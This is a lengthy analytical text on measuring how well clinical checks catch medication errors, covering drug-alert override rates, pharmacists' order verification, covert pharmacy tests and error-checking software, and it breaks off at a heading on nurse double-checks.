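An override rate of 53% is low compared with the rates in most studies, yet a quarter of all alerts were wrongly overridden. If reviewers had found 90% of the overrides appropriate, only 5.3% of alerts would have been wrongly overridden at the same override rate.

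These figures also imply that prescribers heeded at most 65% of the valid alerts. That share assumes that all 470 heeded alerts were valid, which would bring the total number of valid alerts to 719. But prescribers probably also obeyed some mistaken warnings, perhaps by not prescribing a drug the patient needed, and every such case lowers the share. The study did not review the heeded alerts, so the true figure is unknown.

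The 53% average also combines very different rates. Reviewers judged 92% of allergy overrides appropriate but only 12% of kidney overrides. A clinic with more allergy alerts and fewer kidney alerts would get a higher average from the same doctors. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) found a similar pattern in a 793-bed hospital. Prescribers there overrode 73% of alerts, and about 60% of those overrides were appropriate, ranging from 98% for duplicate drugs to 2.2% for kidney function.

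### Why override rates and errors can move apart

One might expect the types of alert that doctors override most to be the ones they get wrong most. This table combines the clinic study by Cho and colleagues with the intensive care study, which is one of the 23 in the review by Poly and colleagues:

| Type of alert | Setting | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | Primary care | 78.2% | 29.4% |
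| Kidney function | Intensive care | 97.1% | 87.5% |
| Drug interaction | Intensive care | 91.9% | 82.0% |
| Allergy | Intensive care | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | Intensive care | 2.3% | 14.3% |

Intensive care doctors overrode nearly every kidney alert and were usually right. They hardly ever overrode the alerts about older patients, but reviewers disagreed with 18 of the 21 overrides they examined. Those alerts seem to have been well targeted, which would explain both why doctors mostly obeyed them and why the rare override was usually a mistake. (The override rates cover all alerts of each type, whereas reviewers judged only selected ones.)

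The primary care doctors did much worse on kidney alerts. Cho and colleagues reviewed 289 overrides and judged 85 appropriate, typically because the patient's kidney function had dipped only briefly or was close to the threshold. Reviewers agreed with 32% of the overrides that prescribers justified by saying the patient had tolerated the drug before. That reason is easy to give for a repeat prescription, such as the ramipril request from the patient with high potassium. But kidney function can decline between renewals, so tolerating a drug last year is weak evidence that it is safe now. Reviewers still judged 36% of overrides on renewals appropriate, compared with 2 of 43 on new prescriptions.

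Cho and colleagues also compared 25 frequent overriders with 10 who overrode less often. The frequent overriders overrode 95% of their alerts and the others 79%. Reviewers judged about the same share of overrides appropriate in both groups, 28.4% and 31.6% respectively, so the frequent group made about 68 wrong overrides per 100 alerts and the other group about 54. The frequent group heeded only 5 of every 100 alerts, so even if all 5 were valid, they heeded at most 7% of their valid alerts. The equivalent maximum for the other group is 28%. An unusually high personal override rate was therefore a useful warning sign here, where most alerts were valid and colleagues had received the same kinds of alert.

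All these figures depend on the reviewers' standards and on the cases they sample. The 12% and 29.4% figures for kidney overrides come from the same group of clinics in the same three years, but Cho and colleagues sampled only prescribers with more than 20 kidney alerts, which may explain some of the gap. Reviewers within a study usually agree well when they apply fixed criteria. Poly and colleagues report kappa values between 0.79 and 0.97, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. But another team might reject the standard that those reviewers applied consistently.

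### Harm after overrides

If reviewers' judgements are sound, patients should come to more harm after overrides judged inappropriate. The intensive care study tested this. Between July 2016 and April 2017, two pharmacists judged 2,448 overrides and found 81.6% appropriate. Separate reviewers, who didn't know these verdicts, looked for injuries that the drug might have caused. They found 16.5 possible or definite adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an event were about six times higher after an inappropriate override.

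This is good evidence that the reviewers identified real risks, but it doesn't prove that heeding the alerts would have prevented the injuries. The study was observational, and very sick patients may be harder to prescribe for and more likely to deteriorate. Only 4 of the 56 events were definitely due to the drug. Many of the others were lengthened QT intervals, a change on the heart tracing that patients can't feel but that raises the risk of a dangerous rhythm. One patient, whose QT interval was already long on admission, had a cardiac arrest after a doctor overrode an interaction alert, and died some days later. The reviewers classed the override as a possible cause.

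Other studies have found similar results. PSNet's *Evaluation of harm associated with high dose-range clinical decision support overrides* describes a study of maximum-dose alerts in intensive care, most often for insulin, in which reviewers judged almost 90% of overrides appropriate. Poly and colleagues report that study's event rates as 5.0 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones. PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in the intensive care* (2017) describes an earlier study that drew on more than 47,000 overrides and identified only seven adverse drug events, which were also more likely after inappropriate overrides.

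O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts, and only five assessed clinical outcomes such as harm to patients. The share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to more than 90% across studies.

### The McCoy framework

Reviewing only the overrides leaves out the alerts that doctors obeyed, some of which they should have ignored. McCoy and colleagues published a framework in 2012 that covers both. Reviewers ask two questions about each alert: was it right to appear for this patient, and was the clinician's response right? The answers produce four outcomes. Park and colleagues used the framework on their 382 alerts in Seoul, with these results:

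| | Response right | Response wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert valid** | Successful alert: 13 | Failure to respond: 15 |
| **Alert not valid** | Justified override: 340 | Unintended harm from the alert: 8 |

In six further cases the alert was not valid and the reviewers couldn't judge the response, because this passive system doesn't ask for reasons.

Doctors overrode 355 of 382 alerts, or 92.9%. In 340 of those cases, they were correctly ignoring bad advice. In the other 15, they overrode a valid alert. Those failures are few but worrying, because only 28 alerts were valid. Doctors heeded 13 of them, a catch rate of 46%. With so few valid alerts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 64%.

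Doctors responded wrongly to only about 2% of the invalid alerts. Together with their response rate for valid alerts, this gives a signal detection d′ of about 1.9, so these doctors were fairly good at telling valid alerts from invalid ones. They were also very reluctant to change an order, which is understandable when 93% of the warnings are irrelevant.

McCoy's team found an initial override rate of 82%, not far from the 93% in Seoul, but clinicians handled valid alerts differently. Reviewers considered 391 of the 487 kidney-injury alerts valid and judged the providers' response wrong in 82 cases. Even if all 82 involved valid alerts, providers responded suitably to at least 309 of the 391, or 79%, though sometimes only hours later. Comparing only the two hospitals' override rates would miss most of that difference.

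Reviewers have to make difficult judgements to apply the framework. McCoy's reviewers initially agreed on 78% of responses. In Seoul the kappa for responses was 0.28, which researchers conventionally call fair, and the group settled the disagreements by discussion. The results are therefore approximate, but a hospital's managers can still learn much more from them than from an override rate.

### Alert fatigue

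The usual explanation for wrong overrides is *alert fatigue*: clinicians see so many irrelevant warnings that they start to dismiss important ones. This is plausible and fits the Seoul figures, but few researchers have defined alert fatigue precisely enough to test it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts aimed at physicians. Only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

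Ray and colleagues propose to measure fatigue as a sustained fall from an established baseline in the rate of appropriate responses to alerts, after allowing for other causes. If clinicians responded appropriately to 85% of alerts in a system's first year and to 70% in each of the next two, while staffing and patient mix stayed the same, that would count as fatigue. A steady 50% from the first day would be worse care, but the cause would have to be something other than fatigue, such as unclear wording or doctors who disagree with the rule.

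The remedy depends on why doctors override alerts. If they are fatigued, they should override every type of alert more often, and showing fewer alerts should help. If they underestimate one particular danger, showing fewer alerts won't correct that, but explaining the danger more clearly might.

A rising override rate would not meet the proposed definition. When the Boston hospital changed its software, overrides rose along with the number of poor alerts, and many of the additional overrides may have been correct. The definition is hard to apply, however, because somebody has to judge responses case by case for years, starting before fatigue sets in. Many hospitals have had alerts for too long to obtain that baseline. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the measure.

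### Pharmacists' overrides

Pharmacists also see alerts when they review or dispense an order, but there is much less evidence about their overrides. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* examined 11,350 serious ("red") alerts that physicians and pharmacists at a hospital in Jeddah overrode in the last four months of 2020. Of these, 57% were about drug interactions, 41% about doses and 2% about allergies. Both professions were most likely to respond appropriately to allergy alerts and less likely to do so for dose alerts.

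The study included only alerts that clinicians had overridden, so it can't provide an override rate for pharmacists. It does suggest that pharmacists have trouble with the same alerts as doctors. If so, a second check adds less protection than a hospital might assume. A pharmacist who sees a warning the doctor has just dismissed may reasonably think the doctor had a good reason. Neither will get a warning about a danger missing from the database.

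### Dangerous orders without an alert

Override studies only cover orders that triggered an alert, so they miss the dangerous orders that the software failed to flag. Hospitals can look for these by entering unsafe orders for made-up patients and recording whether the software flags them. In the United States, the Leapfrog Group, a non-profit that rates hospitals, runs such a test. The average score rose from about 54% in 2009 to 66% in 2018, so even in 2018 the average hospital's software failed to respond properly to about a third of the test orders.

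These seeded errors test the software but not the clinician, because the person entering the orders knows they are unsafe and isn't treating anyone. To estimate how many dangerous orders the software and clinician stop together, we need a result for each. If the software warns about 66 of 100 dangerous orders and doctors heed 46% of the valid warnings, as they did in Seoul, about 30 of the 100 orders would be stopped. The two figures come from different countries and different kinds of alert, so the 30 is only an illustration, and it leaves out any errors that doctors notice themselves.

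### From an override rate to a baseline

An override rate has the same weakness as an approval rate: it becomes informative only when combined with a second number, in this case the share of alerts that are valid. Together they set a ceiling:

**highest possible share of valid alerts heeded = (100% − override rate) ÷ share of alerts that are valid**

If 30% of a hospital's alerts are valid and its doctors override 90% of all alerts, they accept at most a third of the valid ones. That would be strong evidence of a weak check. The hospital could estimate the share of valid alerts by auditing a random sample, without judging any of the doctors' responses.

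The override rate sets a ceiling on how many valid alerts doctors could have heeded, but that ceiling is too high to be useful when few alerts are valid. In the Seoul sample, doctors overrode 93% of alerts and did not override the other 27. Since 28 alerts were valid, they could have heeded as many as 27 of those. They actually heeded 13, which only the case-by-case review could show.

The baseline as practised for drug alerts is therefore how often clinicians act on valid warnings and how often invalid ones lead them to change a sound order. An AI that answered alerts in place of doctors would need to be measured on both. If it had obeyed every alert in the Seoul sample, its override rate would have been zero, but it would have acted on 354 irrelevant warnings as well as the 28 it was right to act on.

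## How many errors does a pharmacist's check catch?

Pharmacists check medicines at three points. In hospitals, they verify a doctor's order before the drug goes to the patient. They inspect the filled product to make sure the right tablets are in the bottle and the right instructions are on the label. At a shop counter, they screen a customer's prescriptions for problems, such as two drugs that are dangerous together.

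The evidence on all of these checks is thin. In a simulation with planted errors, hospital pharmacists recognised about two thirds of the unsafe orders. In a covert test, fewer than half of the retail pharmacies tested gave an adequate warning about a dangerous pair of drugs. Researchers have estimated how many errors remain in filled products at the end of the process, but not how many a pharmacist had already caught.

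### Verifying a hospital order

*Order verification* is a pharmacist's review of a prescriber's medication order before the pharmacy releases the drug. The doctor signs the order on a computer, and it appears in a queue on the pharmacist's screen. The pharmacist then checks the order against the patient's record. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* lists the patient's kidney function, age, sex, weight, allergies and other drugs as things to check, along with the new drug's dose, route, frequency and duration. The pharmacist approves the order if everything fits, and otherwise corrects it or contacts the doctor. Inspectors of American hospitals expect pharmacists to review nearly every order this way, except when waiting could harm the patient.

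In one American hospital, a patient's insulin order was supposed to change from 18 units to 16, but somebody entered 16 units per kilogram of body weight. That came to 984 units, about sixty times the intended dose. A pharmacist noticed and had it corrected. Many errors are harder to see, like the high potassium result in the ramipril example.

### Seconds per order

In *Design and evaluation of an electronic prospective medication order review system*, Ojha, Anderson and colleagues (2024) timed pharmacists at the Mayo Clinic's hospitals as they verified orders for ten common drugs, including acetaminophen, laxatives and potassium chloride. The median verification took 10 seconds. A quarter took 4 seconds or less, and a quarter took 34 seconds or more.

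Nobody can read a patient's allergies, kidney results and drug list in four seconds, but a pharmacist with six orders for one patient may read the record once and then approve all six in quick succession. The researchers timed each review from the previous approval, or from when the pharmacist opened the queue if that was later, so all the reading would count towards the first order and the other five would look careless. The total time per patient would be a fairer measure.

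Ojha and colleagues also discuss an earlier study, in which researchers used screen-capture software to time pharmacists at an academic medical centre. The researchers expected complex orders to take longer. They graded each drug's complexity by how much orders for it vary, whether a national safety body lists it as a high-alert drug, and how complex pharmacists thought it was. Then they timed 30 orders in each grade:

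| Complexity of the order | Average review time |
|---|---|
| Low | 8.0 seconds |
| Moderate | 23.7 seconds |
| High | 18.6 seconds |

The main analysis found no statistically significant difference in the time pharmacists spent on orders of different complexity. This doesn't show that they spend the same time on every order, because the sample was small and the times varied enormously. Moderate-complexity orders took an estimated 15.6 seconds longer than low-complexity ones (p = 0.113), but the data are compatible with anything from about 4 seconds less to 35 seconds more. A secondary analysis did find that high-complexity orders took longer than low-complexity ones.

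The study is better evidence that verification is quick, since pharmacists took less than 20 seconds on average to verify even the most complex drugs. The researchers suspected that pharmacists spent some of this time on practical matters, such as working out when to give antibiotic doses. A long review may therefore contain no more safety checking than a short one.

### 7,187 intercepted errors

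Cabri, Barsegyan and colleagues (2021) asked pharmacists at 11 American hospitals to spend six weeks in early 2019 recording the prescribing errors they caught during order verification. An error counted if the pharmacist raised it and the doctor accepted the change. The pharmacists recorded 7,187 errors, of which about a third were wrong doses, rates or frequencies and a fifth were duplicate drugs. Reviewers at the hospitals judged that 3,349 could have caused serious harm and that 175, including an insulin order, could have been life-threatening.

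These pharmacists plainly did more than sign. But the study gives no catch rate because Cabri and colleagues didn't count missed errors, which they say need further research.

The number of recorded errors also depends on how diligently pharmacists record them. Hospitals in the study recorded between 4 and 87 errors per 1,000 patient days, with a median of 39. Two community hospitals, each with 250 beds and each already recording interceptions before the study began, recorded 533 and 38 errors. Worse prescribing at the first hospital probably doesn't explain a fourteenfold difference. Pharmacists at the second may have resolved more problems with doctors on ward rounds, which the study excluded, or they may have recorded fewer of the errors they caught, since recording was voluntary.

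To calculate a catch rate, the errors made and the errors intercepted must be counted in the same orders, using the same definition of an error. Cabri and colleagues cite studies that found 8.8 to 14.7 prescribing errors per 100 orders, and another in which pharmacists at two children's hospitals intercepted 4.5 to 4.9 errors per 1,000 orders. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a catch rate of between 3% and 6%, but this figure is nearly useless because the studies covered different hospitals and may have defined errors differently.

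Most intercepted errors probably wouldn't have injured anyone. To estimate the money saved, Cabri and colleagues assumed that 2.6% of the serious and life-threatening errors, or about 92 of 3,524, would otherwise have led to an adverse drug event. They based that percentage on other hospitals' tracking systems, so the study didn't measure how many patients the check protected.

Interception logs can overstate the number of errors pharmacists catch as well as understate it. *A Methodological Assessment of Pharmacist Therapeutic Intervention Documentation (TID)* (Alwadie, Naeem and colleagues, 2021) reports that pharmacists at a hospital in Jeddah intervened 14,144 times in three months, on about 9.1% of orders. The researchers called this percentage the rate of prescribing errors. But about a quarter of the interventions they sampled were substitutions of one potassium chloride bag for another,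 which a committee had told pharmacists to make without consulting the doctor. These substitutions brought orders into line with hospital policy, and counting them as caught errors would be misleading.

Pharmacists had also recorded the wrong reason for two thirds of the sampled interventions. Alwadie and colleagues attribute these errors to fatigue, since the documentation would take about four hours a day at a minute and a half per entry.

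### 92 reported errors in 1.9 million orders

Gorbach (2013), in *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations*, counted errors that pharmacists had missed at a large medical centre in Houston. Fifty pharmacists handled 1,887,751 orders between July 2011 and June 2012, and the hospital's reporting system contained 92 verification errors, or 4.87 per 100,000 orders. Kevin Garey, one of the researchers, told Pharmacy Times that his main conclusion was how "remarkably safe" the process was.

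The number can't support that conclusion, because reporting was voluntary. A missed error was counted only if somebody later noticed it, traced it to the verification step and filed a report. Suppose 1% of the orders, about 18,900, were faulty. The same 92 reports could mean that pharmacists caught 99.5% of the faults and staff reported all the rest, or that pharmacists caught only two thirds and staff reported roughly one in 70 of the 6,300 or so that were missed.

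Another problem is that the denominator includes all 1.9 million orders. Nearly all of them were presumably sound, and a pharmacist can't miss an error in a sound order. A hospital whose doctors rarely made mistakes would therefore have a low rate of verification errors even if its pharmacists approved everything.

Gorbach's comparison between workloads is more useful than the overall rate. The error rate rose with the number of orders each pharmacist verified per shift (p = 0.007). According to Drug Topics' *Pharmacist error rate rises as workload climbs* (2015), the risk was highest above 400 orders per shift. A pharmacist who verifies 400 orders in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, assuming no breaks, phone calls or other work. The errors were reported voluntarily, but the comparison can still be sound if staff report the same share of errors on busy and quiet shifts. If they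 report a smaller share on busy shifts because they have less time, the true effect of workload is larger than the study found.

The comparison also has to use mistakes per order, because a pharmacist who verifies twice as many orders with the same care will make twice as many mistakes in a shift. Only a rise in mistakes per order would show that the check gets worse under pressure.

Thirty-one of the 50 pharmacists made at least one error, so the errors weren't confined to a few careless people. Gorbach found no significant effect of a pharmacist's age, degree or experience.

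### Test orders with seeded errors

Saad, Sweet and colleagues (2007) measured a catch rate directly in *Pharmacist recognition of and adherence to medication-use policies and safety practices*. They wrote 50 test orders and had 25 pharmacists process them in a simulation. Sixteen orders posed a safety problem and 26 needed no special action. The other eight broke administrative rules about which products the hospital stocked and which drugs its committee had restricted.

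| Problem in the order | Recognised | Acted on properly |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 67.3% | 64.5% |
| Product not standard at the hospital | 98.9% | 96.6% |
| Restricted by the hospital's committee | 98.5% | 92.4% |

The pharmacists missed about a third of the safety problems but hardly any of the administrative ones. This may be because the drug's name is often enough to reveal an administrative problem, while a safety problem tends to show up only when the pharmacist compares the order with the patient's record. When pharmacists in the study didn't respond correctly, it was often because they weren't sure whose responsibility the problem was or didn't think it important.

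In the formula for errors removed, the catch rate was 67% and the share of catches acted on was about 96%. These pharmacists nearly always acted on a safety problem once they had recognised it, so helping them notice more problems would improve their check. Giving them more authority to refuse orders would achieve little.

The real catch rate could well be lower. Nearly half of the test orders contained a problem, and people detect fewer faults when faults are rare. The simulation also lacked the interruptions of a working pharmacy. But pharmacists on a ward may know the patient, and ordering software has changed a lot since 2007. With only 25 pharmacists and 16 unsafe orders, the result depends heavily on which problems the researchers chose.

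A South Korean study permits a rough estimate from real orders. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) covers orders for anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. At one large hospital in 2020, pharmacists' routine review found errors in 812 of 75,200 orders, or 1.1%. On two days in 2024, at least two pharmacists independently examined every anticoagulant order at the same hospital and found errors in 12 of 466, or 2.6%.

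If 2.6% of the orders in 2020 were also faulty, routine review caught about 42% of the errors. With only twelve errors, chance alone could put the catch rate anywhere from about 24% to 81%, and prescribing may have changed in four years. Jeong and colleagues think the difference partly reflects how intensively pharmacists reviewed the orders. Even so, the comparison suggests that the errors pharmacists record may not include all the errors there are.

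### A second pharmacist for cancer drugs

Many hospitals have a second pharmacist verify orders for cancer drugs, because the gap between an effective dose and a dangerous one is small. *Evaluating the Impact of Pharmacist Dual Verification of Anticancer Therapy* (Stonerock, Clark and colleagues, 2023) examined this practice at the Mayo Clinic. The researchers looked at about 300,000 orders from January 2019 to June 2021 and counted the changes made after the first pharmacist had approved them.

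Of these orders, 7,634 (2.6%) changed at the second check. The most common changes were to the drug's administration rate (1,962), the start time (1,219) and a note to the pharmacy (777). The dose changed by more than 10% in only 99 orders (0.03%).

Those 99 changes are the most likely to have mattered clinically. A wrong infusion rate can also harm a patient, depending on the drug, but a new start time is often for convenience, and a note may not affect treatment at all. So the second check made an important difference in at least some of the 99 cases and in at most 7,634 cases overall, probably much closer to 99.

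The study shows how rarely the second pharmacist changed a dose, but not how well either pharmacist checked, because nobody counted the errors both missed. The two-reviewer estimate can't supply that count, because the second pharmacist knew a colleague had already approved the order and saw only what that colleague had let through.

A check that changes one dose in 3,000 may still be worth having. The 99 large dose changes amount to about three a month, and an overdose of a cancer drug can kill. More than half of these changes involved ten drugs, so a hospital could keep the second check for those drugs and drop it for others. Stonerock and colleagues question whether the second check is necessary for every order. A hospital that dropped it would have to monitor how the first pharmacists' checking changed, since people may check more carefully when nobody checks after them.

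### Running software beside the pharmacists

Ojha and colleagues timed the Mayo pharmacists as part of a larger experiment on whether software could verify routine orders. A team of pharmacists wrote rules for the ten drugs, covering dose, route, frequency, allergies, laboratory results, duplicates and interactions. For several days in April 2022, the software applied these rules to 13,404 real orders while pharmacists verified the same orders as usual. The pharmacists couldn't see the software's results, which had no effect on care.

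| | Pharmacist approved the order as written | Pharmacist rejected it, or it was changed or cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| **Software passed it** | 7,388 | 105 |
| **Software flagged it** | 5,745 | 166 |

Pharmacists had approved 98.6% of the orders that the software passed, compared with 98.0% of all orders. A program that passed every order without checking any would have done nearly as well on this measure.

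If the pharmacists were always right, the software had a catch rate of 61% (166 of 271) and a needless-stop rate of 44% (5,745 of 13,133). The designers made the rules strict on purpose. In their planned system, a pharmacist would give each flagged order the usual review, so a needless stop would take little more work than the present arrangement does.

The catch rate of 61% understates the software's performance. The researchers read the records for the 105 orders that it had passed, and most of the changes had little to do with safety. Fifty-one were scheduling changes, such as moving a dose to before a meal. In 19 cases both the software and the pharmacist spotted a duplicate order but kept different copies. In 14 the prescriber had withdrawn the order before the pharmacist approved it, and in 9 the pharmacist had only changed the cabinet that would supply the drug. The researchers found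 no significant safety concern in any of the 105.

A log would count all 271 orders in these records as interventions, but many of the changes were practical corrections, and some were debatable. For example, the rules for the anti-nausea drug ondansetron used heart tracings from the past seven days, while some pharmacists relied on tracings that were months old.

The researchers examined disagreements in the other direction much less thoroughly. Pharmacists approved 5,745 orders that the software flagged, and the researchers counted all of these as the software's mistakes. They reported which rules the orders had broken, most often those on dose, route and frequency, but did not read the patients' records to see whether a pharmacist had missed a real error. If 2% of those orders contained an error, the pharmacists would have missed errors in about 115 orders. A blinded re-review of a random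 sample could have provided an estimate.

The study treated the pharmacist as the "gold standard" and counted the software as wrong whenever the two disagreed, so the software could not score higher than the pharmacist. This design assumes that the pharmacist's check works as it is supposed to on paper, and it leaves unknown how well the check works in practice.

### Checking the filled product

After an order is approved, somebody picks the drug, counts it and labels it. The final check compares the contents and label with the doctor's order, so it requires attention more than clinical judgement.

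The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory estimates the accuracy of community pharmacies at 98.3%, based on 77 errors in 4,481 prescriptions. At that rate, a pharmacy that fills 250 prescriptions a day would make about four errors daily. The Center for Health Design describes a nationwide American study in which investigators found such errors by comparing the doctor's written order with the contents and label of at least 100 prescriptions at each pharmacy. A pharmacist confirmed each error and corrected it before the patient received the drug. This method is far better than waiting for reports, because the investigators checked every prescription in their sample for errors.

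The 98.3% accuracy, though, is for the pharmacy's whole process, not just the pharmacist's check. If technicians made errors in 5% of prescriptions and 1.7% were still wrong at the end, the check caught about two thirds of the errors. If technicians made errors in only 2%, it caught about one in seven. An investigator would have to inspect the same prescriptions before and after the check to find out how many errors it caught.

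The Pennsylvania advisory also analysed 1,044 reported errors, of which 587 reached the patient. The true share that pharmacies stopped could easily be lower than the remaining 44%, because the count leaves out errors that reached a patient and were never noticed. Better evidence is scarce. The American Public Health Association said in *Improving Public Health by Advancing a Multicomponent Approach* (2024) that only limited data exist on the types and rates of dispensing errors in outpatient pharmacies, which filled nearly 4.5 billion prescriptions in 2022.

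Since the check needs little clinical judgement, a trained technician might do it as well as a pharmacist. Seeded errors are the natural way to compare them, because both can inspect the same products. The test should report catch rates, since overall accuracy barely shows the difference. Suppose a tester puts 10 wrong doses among 1,000, and the pharmacist catches 7 and the technician 9. If neither rejects a correct dose, their accuracies are 99.7% and 99.9%, although the pharmacist missed three times as many errors. Someone who approved all 1,000 doses without looking would be 99% accurate.

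A technician who matched the pharmacist on this test would be a suitable replacement for the pharmacist only on this check. The result wouldn't show that the technician could spot an unsafe dose that the doctor ordered and the pharmacy filled as ordered.

### Covert tests at the shop counter

In 2016 the *Chicago Tribune* sent 15 reporters to 255 pharmacies in Illinois and neighbouring states with a Chicago doctor's prescriptions for pairs of drugs that can be dangerous together. The reporters answered questions truthfully but didn't say that they were journalists. According to CJR's *How The Chicago Tribune used ‘rock-solid science’ to shake up pharmacies* (2017), 52% of the pharmacies failed to give an adequate warning about the interaction.

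The remaining 48% is the catch rate for the whole check, from reading the prescriptions to speaking to the customer. With 255 pharmacies, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. Performance varied a lot between pharmacies. *Chicago pharmacies often sell risky drug combinations without warning customers* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports failure rates of 72% for independent pharmacies and 63% for the chain CVS.

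This test is stronger evidence than any interception log, because the reporters knew that every pair was dangerous and the staff didn't know they were being tested. But it can't show which part of the check failed. Some pharmacists may not have noticed the interaction, while others may have dismissed a computer warning or assumed that the doctor had already weighed the risk. The Tribune's own reporting, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Dangerous Doses Drug mix leaves woman fighting for life*, describes how pharmacists tend to defer to doctors and often ignore alerts because there are so many. The result for the customer is the same in each case, but more training would help only the pharmacists who didn't recognise the danger.

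The test didn't measure needless warnings either. For that, the reporters would have needed to present some harmless pairs as well.

In response to the test, CVS, Walgreens and Wal-Mart promised changes covering 22,000 shops, including extra training for 123,000 pharmacists and technicians, and the governor of Illinois proposed new rules on warning customers. Only another covert test could show whether pharmacies caught more errors afterwards.

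Earlier tests had given mixed results. *Drug-Drug Interactions* describes a 1996 *JAMA* study in which Cavuto and colleagues tried to fill prescriptions for the antibiotic erythromycin and the allergy drug terfenadine at 50 pharmacies around Washington. Together these drugs can cause a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm. Pharmacist's Letter's *positive side to the recent news about pharmacists* reports that most pharmacists detected the problem and acted on it, but says too many filled both prescriptions without a warning. It also calls the study "not a particularly good" one. *U.S. News & World Report* ran a larger test the same year, sending reporters to pharmacies in seven cities, and well over half of the pharmacists failed to warn them (Picayune Item's *Don't rely on pharmacies to catch drug interactions, part 1*).

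A recent test in Saudi Arabia produced a much lower catch rate. In *Evaluation of community pharmacists’ knowledge and real-world practices in drug interaction management* (2026), people posing as patients made 134 visits to pharmacies in four cities and asked for pairs of drugs that interact. Pharmacists recognised the interaction in 14.9% of visits and supplied both drugs in 84.3%. The review took less than a minute in 59% of visits. Pharmacists usually didn't ask whether the customer was taking anything else.

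This is only a partial replication of the Chicago test. In 86.6% of the visits the pharmacist supplied the drugs without asking for a prescription, so there was usually no doctor's decision to check. The drug pairs also differed. The most common was the painkiller ibuprofen with the diuretic furosemide, which many patients take together under supervision. The result is good evidence that these pharmacies offered little protection, but it doesn't show that checking has got worse since 2016 or is worse there than in Chicago.

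Pharmacists may also notice a fault but not act on it effectively. *Evaluation of Community Pharmacists’ Competences in Identifying and Resolve Drug-Related Problems* describes a covert test with a faulty prescription for a child. None of the pharmacists contacted the doctor or sent the customer back. The researchers suggest pharmacists may expect doctors to resent the interference. In an earlier, similar study by Palaian and colleagues, 38% of the pharmacists referred the customer to a doctor.

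### Software for pharmacists' checks

Developers have built several tools to help pharmacies catch errors. Few studies first measure how many errors pharmacists catch without a tool, which is needed to know how much the tool adds.

At Amazon's pharmacy, a technician retypes the doctor's directions in standard wording, and a pharmacist checks the result. A mistake can be fatal, for example if "once weekly" becomes "once daily" for methotrexate, a drug for arthritis and cancer. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is an early study, published by Amazon's pharmacy, of a language model in live use. It introduced MEDIC, a system that suggests wording to the technician and flags discrepancies. During a trial in the live pharmacy, "near-misses" fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%).

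A near-miss here is an error that the pharmacist caught and sent back. The number can fall because technicians make fewer errors, which is good, or because pharmacists catch fewer, which is not. With made-up numbers:

| | Errors typed | Errors caught (near-misses) | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| After, if typing improved | 67 | 54 | 13 |
| After, if pharmacists caught less | 100 | 54 | 46 |

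Near-misses fall by a third in both of the later rows, but in one of them more than twice as many errors reach patients as before. The drop in near-misses is more likely due to better typing, which the tool was designed to improve, but pharmacists may read fluent, standardised wording less carefully. Seeding errors before and after the launch, and comparing how many pharmacists caught, could have distinguished the two explanations. Amazon also kept its underlying near-miss rates confidential, so readers can't tell how common the errors were originally. MEDIC used a small early language model, so its results are weak evidence of what current systems could do.

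The Korean anticoagulant study tested its software against a more thorough standard than the Mayo experiment did. The software combines fixed rules with a statistical model trained on pharmacists' past interventions, and it shows its alerts to pharmacists rather than doctors. At least two pharmacists reviewed each of the 1,880 test orders at three hospitals and found 120 errors. The software flagged all 120, along with 402 of the 1,760 sound orders, a needless-stop rate of 23%.

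There is some reason to doubt the perfect catch rate. Jeong and colleagues urge caution because the test periods lasted between one and five days. The reviewers also assessed the software's alerts, and the article doesn't describe hiding those alerts from them while they looked for errors. A pharmacist who sees no alert on an order may examine it less closely and miss an error that the software also missed. The statistical model also learned from routine reviews, so any faulty order that a pharmacist had approved in 2020 trained it to classify such orders as sound. The fixed rules should limit this problem, since they don't depend on what pharmacists noticed.

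The researchers did not measure how many of the 120 errors pharmacists would have caught in an ordinary review without the software. It could be nearly all of them, in which case the alerts would mainly add work, or, judging by the 2020 figures, fewer than half. They also did not measure how many errors pharmacists would catch with the software under ordinary conditions, when the queue is long and about three quarters of the alerts are needless.

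An older design comes closer to measuring the human check. ECRI's *Pharmacotherapy Alerting System Reduces Order-Verification Errors* (2013) describes a 900-bed hospital where software re-examined orders after pharmacists had verified them. The software sent alerts about possible errors, and the pharmacist received feedback almost immediately. According to the study ECRI summarises, this made verification more accurate. Because the pharmacist had already verified the order without the software's help, every confirmed alert identified an error the pharmacist had missed. A hospital could compare the number of these missed errors with the number of the same kinds that pharmacists corrected during verification. If pharmacists corrected 60 excessive doses in a month and the software found 20 more among the orders they had approved, their catch rate for excessive doses would be at most 75%, since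 the software may have missed some too.

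## Does a second nurse's signature mean a second check?

After the pharmacy releases a drug, a nurse prepares and gives the dose. For children and for riskier drugs, many hospitals require a second nurse to check the dose first, and both nurses sign. The second nurse usually takes part, but researchers who watched nurses at a Sydney children's hospital found that only 1% of the required checks were independent, and that the checks made no detectable difference to the number of errors. A 2026 trial found that independent checks catch more errors, though fewer than simple arithmetic predicts.

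### Independent and primed checks

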